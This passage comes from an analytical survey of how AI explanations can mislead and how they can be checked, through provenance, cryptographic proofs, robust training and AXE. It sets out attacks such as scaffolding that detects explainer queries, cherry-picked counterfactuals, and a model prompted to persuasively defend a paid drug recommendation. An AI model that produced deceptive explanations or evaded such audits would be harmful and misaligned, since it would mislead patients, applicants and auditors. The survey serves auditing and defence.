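One could ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tried this on five collections of 500 questions, each paired with a document. The sentences GPT-4o picked reproduced the answer for 65% to 79% of the questions, depending on the collection, and Gemini 2 Flash's picks did so for 37% to 68%. Newer models may do better.

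Their own method, BLIP, tests sentences instead of asking about them:

1. It splits the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block alone, then the top two, and so on until the original answer comes back. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a search that halves the range each time.
3. It deletes sentences from the end of what remains, first one, then two, then four, as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it restores those sentences and goes back to trying one.
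4. It repeats the third step until it can delete nothing more.

On average, this left 3% to 11% of the document, depending on the collection. The search took about 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question.

Lin and colleagues report that BLIP's passages reproduce the answer 100% of the time, but this follows from the design, since BLIP keeps only passages that pass this test. A more informative test used two sets of questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, compared with 58% to 83% for models asked directly.

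Even so, a passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a scientific paper was published. An entry in the paper's reference list, for a different paper from the same year, can yield the right answer. Only a person can rule this out, so an extended version of BLIP offers several passages to choose from. The same problem can arise with questions about totals and averages. If a document lists the numbers 1 to 5 and somebody asks for the average, the number 3 alone reproduces the answer.

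Lin and colleagues treat any provenance for a wrong answer as incorrect, because no passage would lead a careful person to that answer. I think this slightly understates the method's value as a defence.

A reader who sees the passage may notice that it does not justify the recommendation. A persuasive prompt also has no role in selecting this evidence, because an adversarial explanation attack leaves the answer unchanged and BLIP works from the answer. If a hostile prompt made the tool recommend ibuprofen to everyone, BLIP could delete almost the whole passage without changing the recommendation. Lin and colleagues did not test the method against attackers.

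### Why verified evidence can still mislead

In the ibuprofen case, the trial exists and reports the result that the explanation quotes, so a careful retrieval system would correctly tag the citation as verified. But suppose the trial excluded people with kidney disease, and the explanation mentions neither this nor the patient's own diagnosis. Checking each claim separately would not reveal these omissions, just as it would not expose the bank that chose among several correct explanations.

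BLIP has the same weakness, which is made worse by its bias toward short passages. If the tool recommends ibuprofen whether or not the line about kidney disease is included, BLIP deletes that line as unnecessary and leaves the line about knee pain, which supports the recommendation.

A fuller record could list every document the tool retrieved, including those it did not cite. An auditor could then see that the tool had found a warning about kidneys but not used it. This would not help if the tool had never searched for such a warning, or if a dishonest provider had removed entries from the list.

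### Whether readers use provenance

Lin and colleagues also ran a user study in which eight people judged answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents, sometimes with BLIP's passages, sometimes with passages from an ordinary similarity search, and sometimes with none. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, against 3.1 for the similarity search. Without useful passages, they often searched by keyword instead, typically running about two searches and skimming 18 matches. These participants used BLIP's passages and liked them, but the reported results do not show whether the passages helped them catch wrong answers.

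*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested how reasoning traces affect whether people accept an answer, with 25 people in each group and answers that were wrong half the time. People who saw a trace accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Its pooled figures don't fit that conclusion well, because they imply that both groups accepted roughly 54% of the wrong answers. A provenance record is meant to help people understand how the model reached its answer, but participants rated traces and their summaries as the least helpful explanations for this purpose.

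### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the disclosure duties closest to this subject. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say this duty applies from 2 August 2026. Constable and Hadley quote two further duties that concern text. Providers must add machine-readable marks to generated text, and anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed other deadlines in 2026 and may give existing systems longer to add the marks.

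The marking duty seems to cover an explanation written by a language model, because the explanation is generated text. Whether it covers a bar chart of SHAP values is less clear. Even its application to plain text was in dispute in January, when Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that enforcement should exclude plain text. The duty to inform the public would rarely apply, because a hospital shows its explanations to a doctor and does not publish them.

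Where the marking duty does apply, the mark only has to identify the text as artificial, which the doctor in the ibuprofen case already knows. It need not disclose the prompt, the later edits or the sources, which a provenance record would include.

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, requires more disclosure. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, an advertisement must be recognisable as political and name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target it, recipients must also be told the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation does not govern chatbots, and an explanation of a prescription or a refused loan is not a political advertisement.

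Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nevertheless see it as a model for rules on persuasive AI. A similar rule for the hospital tool would require the provider to disclose that a drug company paid for the recommendation and that the model was prompted to defend it. They acknowledge that such a disclosure depends on what the deploying company chooses to report, and argue that it should be legally binding and open to audit.

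## Checking an explanation from outside and proving how it was computed

A recipient who does not trust the provider's disclosures can try to check an explanation herself. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and explains that she has been in her job for less than five years. She can confirm that this is true and that it is a common reason to refuse a loan. But she cannot see the model, and the real reason may be that she is a foreigner.

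### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her to someone turned away by a club bouncer because of their skin colour. The bouncer says the reason is the person's white shoes. The shoes really are white, so the person has no evidence against him.

In the formal version, an input *x* consists of legitimate features *x_l* and discriminatory features *x_d*, and the provider's classifier *C* secretly uses both. The provider hides this with what Le Merrer and Trédan call a public relations attack:

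1. It computes the real decision, *y = C(x)*.
2. It finds a second classifier *C′* that ignores *x_d* but gives this person the same decision, *C′(x_l) = y*.
3. It explains *C′* and sends that explanation along with *y*.

The second step always succeeds, because *C′* has to agree with *C* about only one person. Any yes-or-no classifier that uses only legitimate features gives her either *y* or the opposite. Reversing all of a classifier's answers also reverses its answer for her, so exactly half of these classifiers give her *y*. With a decision tree, the provider can remove every test of a discriminatory feature and keep the branch that this person took. If the bank's tree uses time in the current job only for foreigners, the pruned tree uses it for everyone.

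An honest bank that used the pruned tree would send the applicant the same decision and explanation, so she cannot tell from them whether her bank is honest.

Comparing cases can expose a false explanation. Suppose a bank says it refused someone a loan because of their job record, income and debts. If another applicant with the same job record, income and debts got the loan, the bank's explanation cannot be the full reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair. A single pair proves that the decision depends on something the bank has not disclosed. Every classifier that uses discriminatory features has at least one incoherent pair, but finding it could require trying every possible input, and a failed search does not prove the provider honest. The evidence in this test comes from the decisions, and the explanations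 add little beyond a list of the features the bank claims to use.

To see how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They counted employment, age, foreigner status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status as discriminatory. Replacing all four of a customer's values with another customer's changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only the entry for sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

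They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of catching such a model when swapping all four features. In fact, 160 pairs give 99.9% confidence, and about 106 are enough for 99%. Swapping only sex and marital status would take about 1,700 pairs. That is manageable for a regulator with the right to query the model, but daunting for an applicant, who would have to file false applications and could be blocked by the bank after a few attempts.

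### Choosing the convenient explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. If a bank can truthfully blame either an applicant's income or her group, it can mislead her by choosing between the two explanations, and it doesn't need a second classifier. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when such a choice is dishonest. Under its definition, a stated criterion, such as changing as few features as possible, ranks all the explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce for a person. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one.

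In their example, Alice learns that she would have got a loan with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob, who runs the model, has said he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so he should have given her the second explanation.

The definition is clear, but an auditor can apply it only to the criterion Bob states, and Bob can choose that criterion after looking at the candidate explanations. Hinns and colleagues work through a case with two standard criteria. The explanation with the fewest changes involves gender, but if Bob claims to minimise the overall distance between the two profiles, the best explanation is one with small changes to income, contract type and age.

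They then ran audits on the Adult dataset of census records, with a provider that secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, rerunning the procedure for 10 people exposed its selective choice of explanations. When it claimed to minimise the number of changed features, rerunning the procedure for the same 10 people revealed nothing, because many explanations tied on that criterion. Extending the audit to 100 people found 8 discrepancies.

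An auditor without the random seeds has more trouble detecting cherry-picking. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, tries random changes and stops at the first one that works, so its results vary from run to run. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned sensitive features and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban produced explanations with fewer changes on average, and so scored better on the usual measure of quality. Differences between seeds were often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking.

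They also prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking if any model and any explanation method are allowed. This follows almost directly from the definition, since every explanation is then possible and no finite search can rule out a better one. Their more practical result is that explanations can contradict a provider's claim to use a simple kind of model. If a bank claims to use a linear formula on income and gender, but its explanations imply that more income helps women and hurts men, no such formula could have produced them.

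Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing as much as possible before the first decision, including the criterion, the seeds and the amount of computation. Ideally, a standard for the whole industry would set these. An auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it, not whether the provider tried twenty others without disclosing them.

### When provider and recipient want different things

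Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that better detection of manipulation would not make post-hoc explanations fit for their purpose. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue. In an adversarial setting, the provider has a reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest.

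Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods measure different things, and nothing in the model makes one of them correct. The provider can therefore choose the method, its settings, the data it compares people with, and the model itself. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. The provider could pick the model whose explanations it prefers and lose little or no accuracy.

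They argue that an outside examiner must be able to query the model to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the decisions. But once she can query it, she can test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations.

This seems right for discrimination, and the search for incoherent pairs is one such test. She should choose the test cases herself, because a provider that selects the audit sample can make a biased model look fair, as *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows. The argument is weaker for the applicant, who has no right to query the model and may mainly want to know how to get the loan. In the example by Hinns and colleagues, Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds, so the cherry-picked explanation was useful to her as well as misleading.

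Even without a single true reason for the refusal, both sides can agree on an explanation method, such as LIME with certain settings. The narrower question of whether the bank ran it properly on the model that refused the loan then has a definite answer.

### How ExpProof works

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system, *ExpProof*, that lets a customer check this while the bank keeps its model secret. It uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a string that binds its maker to a hidden value, such as a model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on hidden data was correct and reveals nothing else about the data. A cheating prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

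ExpProof combines them as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights before any customer arrives. The model's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too.
2. The bank also commits to a secret random number *r_p*. The customer sends her own random number *r_v* with her data. A hash function turns *r_p + r_v* into the random points around her case that LIME needs, so neither side can steer them.
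3. The bank runs the committed model on her case and on every random point, and proves that each answer is correct.
4. Where LIME weights the points by closeness, it uses an exponential function, which proof software handles badly, so ExpProof looks the values up in a table.
5. The bank fits LIME's linear formula to the answers and proves that the fit is close to the best possible one.
6. The customer receives the decision, the explanation and the proof, and her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

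The fifth step contains the main saving. LIME looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise

*l(w) = Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁*,

where *zᵢ* is a random point, *f(zᵢ)* the model's answer, *πᵢ* the point's weight, and the last term keeps the explanation short by penalising large coefficients. Repeating the whole search inside a proof would be slow. But this problem has a companion, its dual, whose value *g* can never exceed the lowest possible value of *l*. The bank therefore supplies its coefficients along with a solution to the dual, and the proof only has to show that the difference between them, the duality gap, is small:

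*l(w) − g ≤ ε*.

If the bank's coefficients give 10.02 and the dual gives 10.00, no other coefficients can improve on the bank's by more than 0.02. The customer can be sure of this without anyone repeating the search.

With standard LIME and 300 random points, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof. The proof was at most 13 KB, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. Yadav and colleagues used a server with 64 processors but did not try to spread the work across them, so a bank could probably generate proofs faster.

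The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. The datasets were Adult, German Credit and another credit dataset, with 14 to 23 features per person. A real credit model with a similar number of features might be close to feasible, but these timings are weak evidence about image classifiers or language models.

They also tested BorderLIME, a variant for customers far from the borderline. If every random point near such a customer gets the same decision, LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME first searches outwards in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it did. A proof for BorderLIME took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for ordinary LIME in the same configuration.

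ExpProof defeats the public relations attack, because the bank cannot explain one model and decide with another. It also stops the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets a harmless explanation. The bank can still choose favourable settings before it commits to them, which is a reason to take them from an industry standard.

### A biased model with a valid proof

The scaffolding attack still works despite all of this. Its biased model, harmless model and detector together form one function, which the bank can commit to. Since ExpProof makes the architecture public, a separate detector might attract attention, but the bank could presumably train a single network to imitate all three. LIME's random points would then trigger the harmless behaviour, and the proof would correctly show that the bank had run LIME on the committed weights.

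Yadav and colleagues concede that ExpProof cannot catch a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations while making biased decisions. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the weights came from a stated procedure. The proof would reveal a training objective that rewarded harmless explanations. It would be less useful against a bank that used an ordinary procedure on data it had labelled with the scaffold's answers, unless somebody also inspected the data.

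Such proofs are developing quickly. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a decision-tree method common for records like a bank's. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the test covered 512 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), a tiny fraction of what a training run involves.

A commitment may be more useful when combined with direct testing, and neither requires LIME. With the race-based model from the COMPAS experiment, an auditor who took real records and changed only the defendant's race would see the label change whenever the detector classified the altered record as real. If every later decision came with a proof that it used the committed model, the provider could not swap in a different model after the audit.

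### Proofs for language models

When a language model writes the explanation, a provider could prove that the model wrote the text, although there is no LIME calculation to prove. In the ibuprofen case, a dishonest provider gave the model a persuasive prompt and left it out of the signed record. A proof that *y = F(W, x, r)* would tie the text *y* to the committed weights *W*, the recorded prompt *x* and a random seed *r*. Without the persuasive prompt, the model would almost certainly have written something else, so the provider could not produce a valid proof for the false record.

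This was far too slow for large models until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 improve on this considerably. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and university and industry collaborators. The other is a rival system described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which also compares the two. The table also draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

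| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen models, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One token by default; optionally every token, by a looser test | Every token, the random sampling and the point where the text stops |

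FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing.

The last row of the table matters most for explanations. A proof of one token verifies almost nothing in a paragraph. The optional policy covers the whole reply, but it allows wording other than the wording the model ranks highest, and an attacker might exploit this. Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. An explanation that ends with "but avoid this drug in kidney disease" could lose that clause and still pass. Sable would detect the cut, but it reveals some of the model's internal values. Solberg estimates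 that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary systems use rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly with the hardware. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every token. A hospital therefore could not get proofs of explanations it already has, because its provider would have to serve the whole-number version from the start. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

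Providers also tend to keep their prompts secret. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove how ordinary commercial systems computed their replies while hiding the prompt and the private reasoning. The main result is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that nothing leaks is unresolved. Even if the method works, someone else must read and approve the hidden prompt. Otherwise, the proof will only show that the provider followed an instruction nobody else has seen.

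If an auditor has the model's weights, *TOPLOC* offers a check that takes less computation. It stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the auditor compares this with her own run of the model. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, but it is statistical and gives no cryptographic guarantee.

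None of these methods shows that an explanation is faithful. The reasoning traces in Young's experiment that left out a planted hint could each carry a valid proof, because the model did write them. If one model recommends the drug and another writes the explanation, a proof about the second model does not show how the first one chose.

LIME could in principle explain a language model's yes-or-no answer with a proof attached, and FlashProve's one-token check would suit this task well. At FlashProve's current speed, proving 300 altered copies of a 1,024-token file would take about 45 minutes on one GPU. Even with the proof, a model that recognised the altered copies could still fool LIME.

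## Adversarial training for explanations that score input features

Proving that a bank ran LIME correctly does not fix LIME's own weaknesses. Developers can try to fix some of these with adversarial training, which means training a system on the worst inputs they can find for it so that it withstands them later. They can apply this to the explainer or to the model it explains.

### Choosing an explanation by its worst case

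Many explainers fit a simple model, such as a linear formula or a short list of rules, to the outputs of a complicated one. The simple model serves as the explanation. Developers usually judge it by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models produce the same output.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) shows that high fidelity can be misleading. Suppose two features always agree in a hospital's data, and the model uses only the second. An explanation that mentions only the first still matches the model on every patient, so its fidelity is perfect even though it names the wrong feature. At another hospital, where the two features vary independently, the explanation no longer matches the model for some patients.

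Their method, ROPE, chooses the explanation with the smallest worst-case error:

*Ê = arg min_E max_{δ ∈ Δ} avg_{p_δ} [ℓ(E(x), B(x))]*

Here *B* is the complicated model, *E* is a candidate explanation, and *ℓ* is the penalty when they disagree. *p_δ* is the original data with every case shifted by *δ*, and *Δ* is the set of shifts the developer wants to prepare for. The rule finds the largest penalty each candidate receives under any shift in *Δ*, then picks the candidate for which that penalty is smallest.

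Suppose explanation A disagrees with the model on 2% of cases before a shift and 30% after it, while explanation B disagrees on 8% before and 10% after. Minimising error on the original data selects A. The worst-case rule selects B, because its highest disagreement rate is 10% and A's is 30%. B's disagreement rate is six percentage points higher than A's if the shift never happens and twenty points lower if it does.

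ROPE's shifts change only a few features, each by a limited amount. If the worst-case error over these shifts is low, changing one feature alone affects the explanation's output and the model's output in nearly the same way. This rules out the false explanation in the hospital example, because changing the first feature alone would change the explanation's output but not the model's.

### How ROPE trains an explanation

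Finding the worst shift for a whole dataset can be too hard to compute. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore let every case have its own worst shift and average the results:

*Ê = arg min_E avg_p [max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))]*

This average is never lower than the original worst-case error, so a small value means that error is also small. But the average can be much higher than the original error. If one shift makes an explanation wrong for half the patients and another makes it wrong for the other half, the original worst-case error is 50%, while the average is 100%.

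For a linear explanation, training then repeats three steps:

1. Take a case and estimate, from the slope of the error, which permitted shift would increase the error most. The limits on the shifts turn this into a linear program, a standard problem that software solves quickly.
2. Apply that shift to the case.
3. Adjust the explanation's coefficients to reduce the error on the shifted case.

Lists of rules have no slope to follow, so for these ROPE samples a number of shifts and uses the worst one.

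Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two California counties. They built each explanation on data from one place and measured its fidelity there and in the other place. The model being explained was a five-layer neural network.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
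|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one formula for everyone | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, separate rules for each subgroup | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The paper measures robustness by the percentage drop in fidelity. By this measure the single formula does best, losing 0% to 3%, compared with 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP. But it loses little because it was a poor description from the start, and on the bail data its fidelity ends at 0.59, below both LIME and SHAP.

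The version with separate rules is more convincing because it has the highest fidelity in every column, both before and after the move. After the move, its fidelity is 0.09 to 0.12 higher than that of the better of LIME and SHAP. Some of this advantage may come from sorting people into subgroups first, since the comparison doesn't include an explanation that used the same subgroups without worst-case training.

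In another test, the model being explained was a simple formula trained on the bail data, so the researchers knew the right explanation. Using the other state's data, ROPE produced coefficients about 38% closer to the true ones than those from LIME or SHAP. These are good results for ordinary changes in data, but the experiments didn't test deliberate attempts to defeat the explainer.

### Training the model so that its attributions stay put

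An attacker who alters a chest X-ray to move the heatmap exploits the model as well as the explainer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, therefore train the model itself. They use Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method that moves from one input *x* to another input *x′* in small steps and adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in a function *f*:

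*IG_i(x, x′) = (x′_i − x_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + t(x′ − x))/∂x_i dt*

The contributions of all the features sum to *f(x′) − f(x)*. For training, *f* is the model's prediction error *ℓ*, and the goal is to minimise

*avg [ℓ(x, y) + λ max_{x′ ∈ N(x, ε)} ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]*.

The first term rewards correct answers *y*. In the second, *N(x, ε)* is the set of all inputs within a small distance *ε* of *x*, and the double bars denote the sum of the contributions' absolute values. The developer sets *λ* to weight stable attributions against accuracy.

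Leaving out the signs matters because large changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a small change to an image adds 3 to the error through one region and subtracts 3 through another. A plain sum gives zero, while the sizes add up to 6. Chen and colleagues prove that with a plain sum and *λ* = 1, their formula becomes the usual adversarial training for predictions. That training therefore gives only weak control over attributions.

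Training alternates between an attack step, which searches near *x* for the *x′* that makes the second term largest, and a gradient step, which adjusts the model to reduce the total. One variant, IG-SUM-NORM, also trains the model to classify *x′* correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested the result with an existing attack that alters an image to move its heatmap while keeping the prediction the same. They counted how many of the 100 most important pixels (1,000 for the flower photos) were still among the most important after the attack. The table compares IG-SUM-NORM with ordinary training and with adversarial training for predictions.

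| Images | Accuracy, ordinary → IG-SUM-NORM | Top pixels kept, ordinary | Top pixels kept, trained for predictions | Top pixels kept, IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% → 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Clothing | 90.9% → 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% → 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% → 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

Training for predictions already brought most of the improvement on flowers, but little on clothing. The error rate on clothing rose from 9.1% to 14.6%, about 60% more mistakes, although Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small. On flowers and traffic signs, a variant without the extra training on predictions lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points and kept almost as many top pixels or slightly more. On clothing, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

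Even after this training, the attack replaced between a quarter and a third of the top pixels, perhaps partly because the training did not fully work. On handwritten digits, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 when training ended, while the prediction error was about 1.

Chen and colleagues also say that a robust attribution need not be correct. A heatmap that highlighted the top left corner of every image would pass their test perfectly.

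### Cheaper training and its limits

Later researchers kept the general approach but changed the penalty, as in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020). Such penalties depend on how quickly the model's slopes change, and calculating this takes extra computation at every training step. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) estimate that training with these penalties takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

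Mehrpanah and colleagues propose getting much of the benefit of adversarial training from a higher learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Many heatmaps show how steeply the model's output rises or falls with each pixel. If the output curves sharply, a tiny change to the image can greatly change these slopes, and therefore the heatmap. Training with large steps tends to settle on solutions where the error changes gently as the weights vary. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, the same is true as the input varies.

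The comparison used a small photo collection, an older type of image network and a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The higher learning rate added almost no training time and gave competitive accuracy, but an explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy.

The benefit often disappears for heatmaps made from attention weights, which show how much weight a transformer gives each part of the image. These weights normally sum to 1, and an attacker can change them more when they can become more concentrated. An attacker can change little if four parts of an image always receive about 25% each, but may be able to shift nearly all the weight from one part to another if a single part can receive 97%. Higher learning rates allow more concentration, so they can make these heatmaps less stable.

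Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by replacing the usual attention with a version whose weights need not sum to 1. They present this as a way to confirm the cause, not as a finished solution. A hospital would need to test the kind of heatmap its doctors see, because good results for one kind may not hold for another.

### Which attacks the training covers

| Attack | Effect of the training |
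|---|---|
| Small changes to the input that move the heatmap | Robust attribution training reduces them, but does not stop them |
| Use of an old explanation on data from a new place | ROPE limits the loss of fidelity |
| A scaffolding that recognises the explainer's queries | No tested protection |
| A provider that picks a convenient explainer or explanation | None |
| Software that rewrites the explanation afterwards | None |

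The defence in the first row is also limited by the size of the attack, because Chen and colleagues train the model only against input changes of size *ε* or smaller.

A dishonest provider could even use this kind of training to hide bias. Popoola and Sheppard's FairX framework penalises a model during training if its explanations depend on a person's group. A lender could use such a penalty to make its model treat groups alike, but a dishonest one could presumably use it to keep race out of the explanations while the model still reproduces biased decisions.

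An inspector could also run ROPE on a model she distrusts. The version that produces rules needs only the model's answers to queries. A scaffolding might detect the shifted copies of real records, since they are artificial too, and give harmless answers for them. A good explanation would then have to match both those answers and the biased answers on the real records. A short list of rules could hardly do both, so a large mismatch between the rules and the model's answers might warn her that something was wrong. However, a complicated model without a scaffolding could produce the same warning, and Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test ROPE on a scaffolding.

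### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

More recently, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) addressed the scaffolding directly in *SHLIME*. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results. They then multiplied LIME's and SHAP's scores for each feature, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to weaker detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline.

The combination, SHLIME, kept the accuracy of its explanations above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its accuracy fell more slowly than LIME's. This helps most against mediocre detectors, but a competent attacker would have little reason to use one because LIME's artificial records are easy to recognise.

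Chauhan and colleagues did not train a detector against SHLIME itself, and they acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP. The test they report uses only the COMPAS data.

Multiplication is also an odd choice for finding hidden bias. In the original attack, LIME gave race a score of zero for one defendant, so multiplying it by SHAP's score for race would give zero however high SHAP's score was. Chauhan and colleagues rejected weighted averages because these lose information when the two methods disagree. But disagreement is useful to an inspector, who could compare the two sets of scores and investigate whenever only one points to race.

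### Checking an explanation against real records

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid the artificial records that a scaffolding recognises. Their method, AXE, does not produce explanations. It scores existing ones by how well the features they name predict the model's answers on real records:

1. Take a real record and the most important feature, or the top few, according to its explanation.
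2. Find the real records most similar to it in those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Use the model's answers for these neighbours to predict its answer for the first record.
4. Repeat for every record and report how often the prediction was right.

The biased model in the COMPAS attack uses only race. If an explanation names race, the neighbours have the same race and label, so the prediction is nearly always right. If it names the made-up feature, the neighbours are a mixture and the prediction is often wrong. A detector of artificial records cannot help the attacker here, because every record is real, so the system gives its biased answers.

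Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten scaffoldings across three datasets. Explanations that named the protected feature, race or gender, scored between 0.96 and 1.00. Those that named a false feature scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten cases.

Two older measures did worse. One, which failed in three cases, changes the features ranked as important in an explanation and checks how much the model's output changes. The other, which failed in seven, changes the supposedly unimportant features instead. Both create artificial records, so they can be fooled in the same way as LIME and SHAP. In a separate comparison, both gave randomly generated explanations surprisingly good scores.

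*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a 100% success rate. It is a shorter version of the 2025 paper and reports the same ten cases. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level, and these ten all use one type of attack.

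The test was also easy in two ways. First, the biased models used only the protected feature, so that one feature was enough to predict almost every answer. If a lender's model combined race with twenty other features, an explanation that correctly put race first might score much lower. Second, the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, so AXE always had the true one to compare with the false ones.

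An auditor who receives a single explanation with a score of 0.74 has no such comparison. She could score every feature herself, but she would then have little need for the provider's explanation. Scores for individual decisions are even coarser. For one diabetes prediction, Rawal and colleagues used five neighbours to score the explanations from four methods. SHAP got 1.0 and LIME got 0.6, a difference of two neighbours.

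Because AXE relies only on real records, it can also miss errors when features always agree. In the hospital example, where two features do, it would give a perfect score to the explanation that names the wrong one. ROPE could expose that mistake by changing one feature at a time, but this requires artificial cases, which a scaffolding may detect.

An attacker who knew about AXE could exploit this by replacing the made-up feature with one closely linked to race, such as a postcode. Race would still score higher if it alone determined the decisions, but the gap could be small. Neither paper tests an attack designed to defeat AXE. The auditor also needs the model's answers for real records that the provider has not selected.

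## Adversarial training for language models that write explanations

An attacker who alters an image to change its heatmap has to keep the image close to the original, so a developer can search the nearby images for the worst one. Written explanations have no such limit. A model defending a wrong answer can change every sentence, and its most persuasive explanation may look nothing like an honest one. Developers can find these persuasive defences of wrong answers by training a language model to write them.

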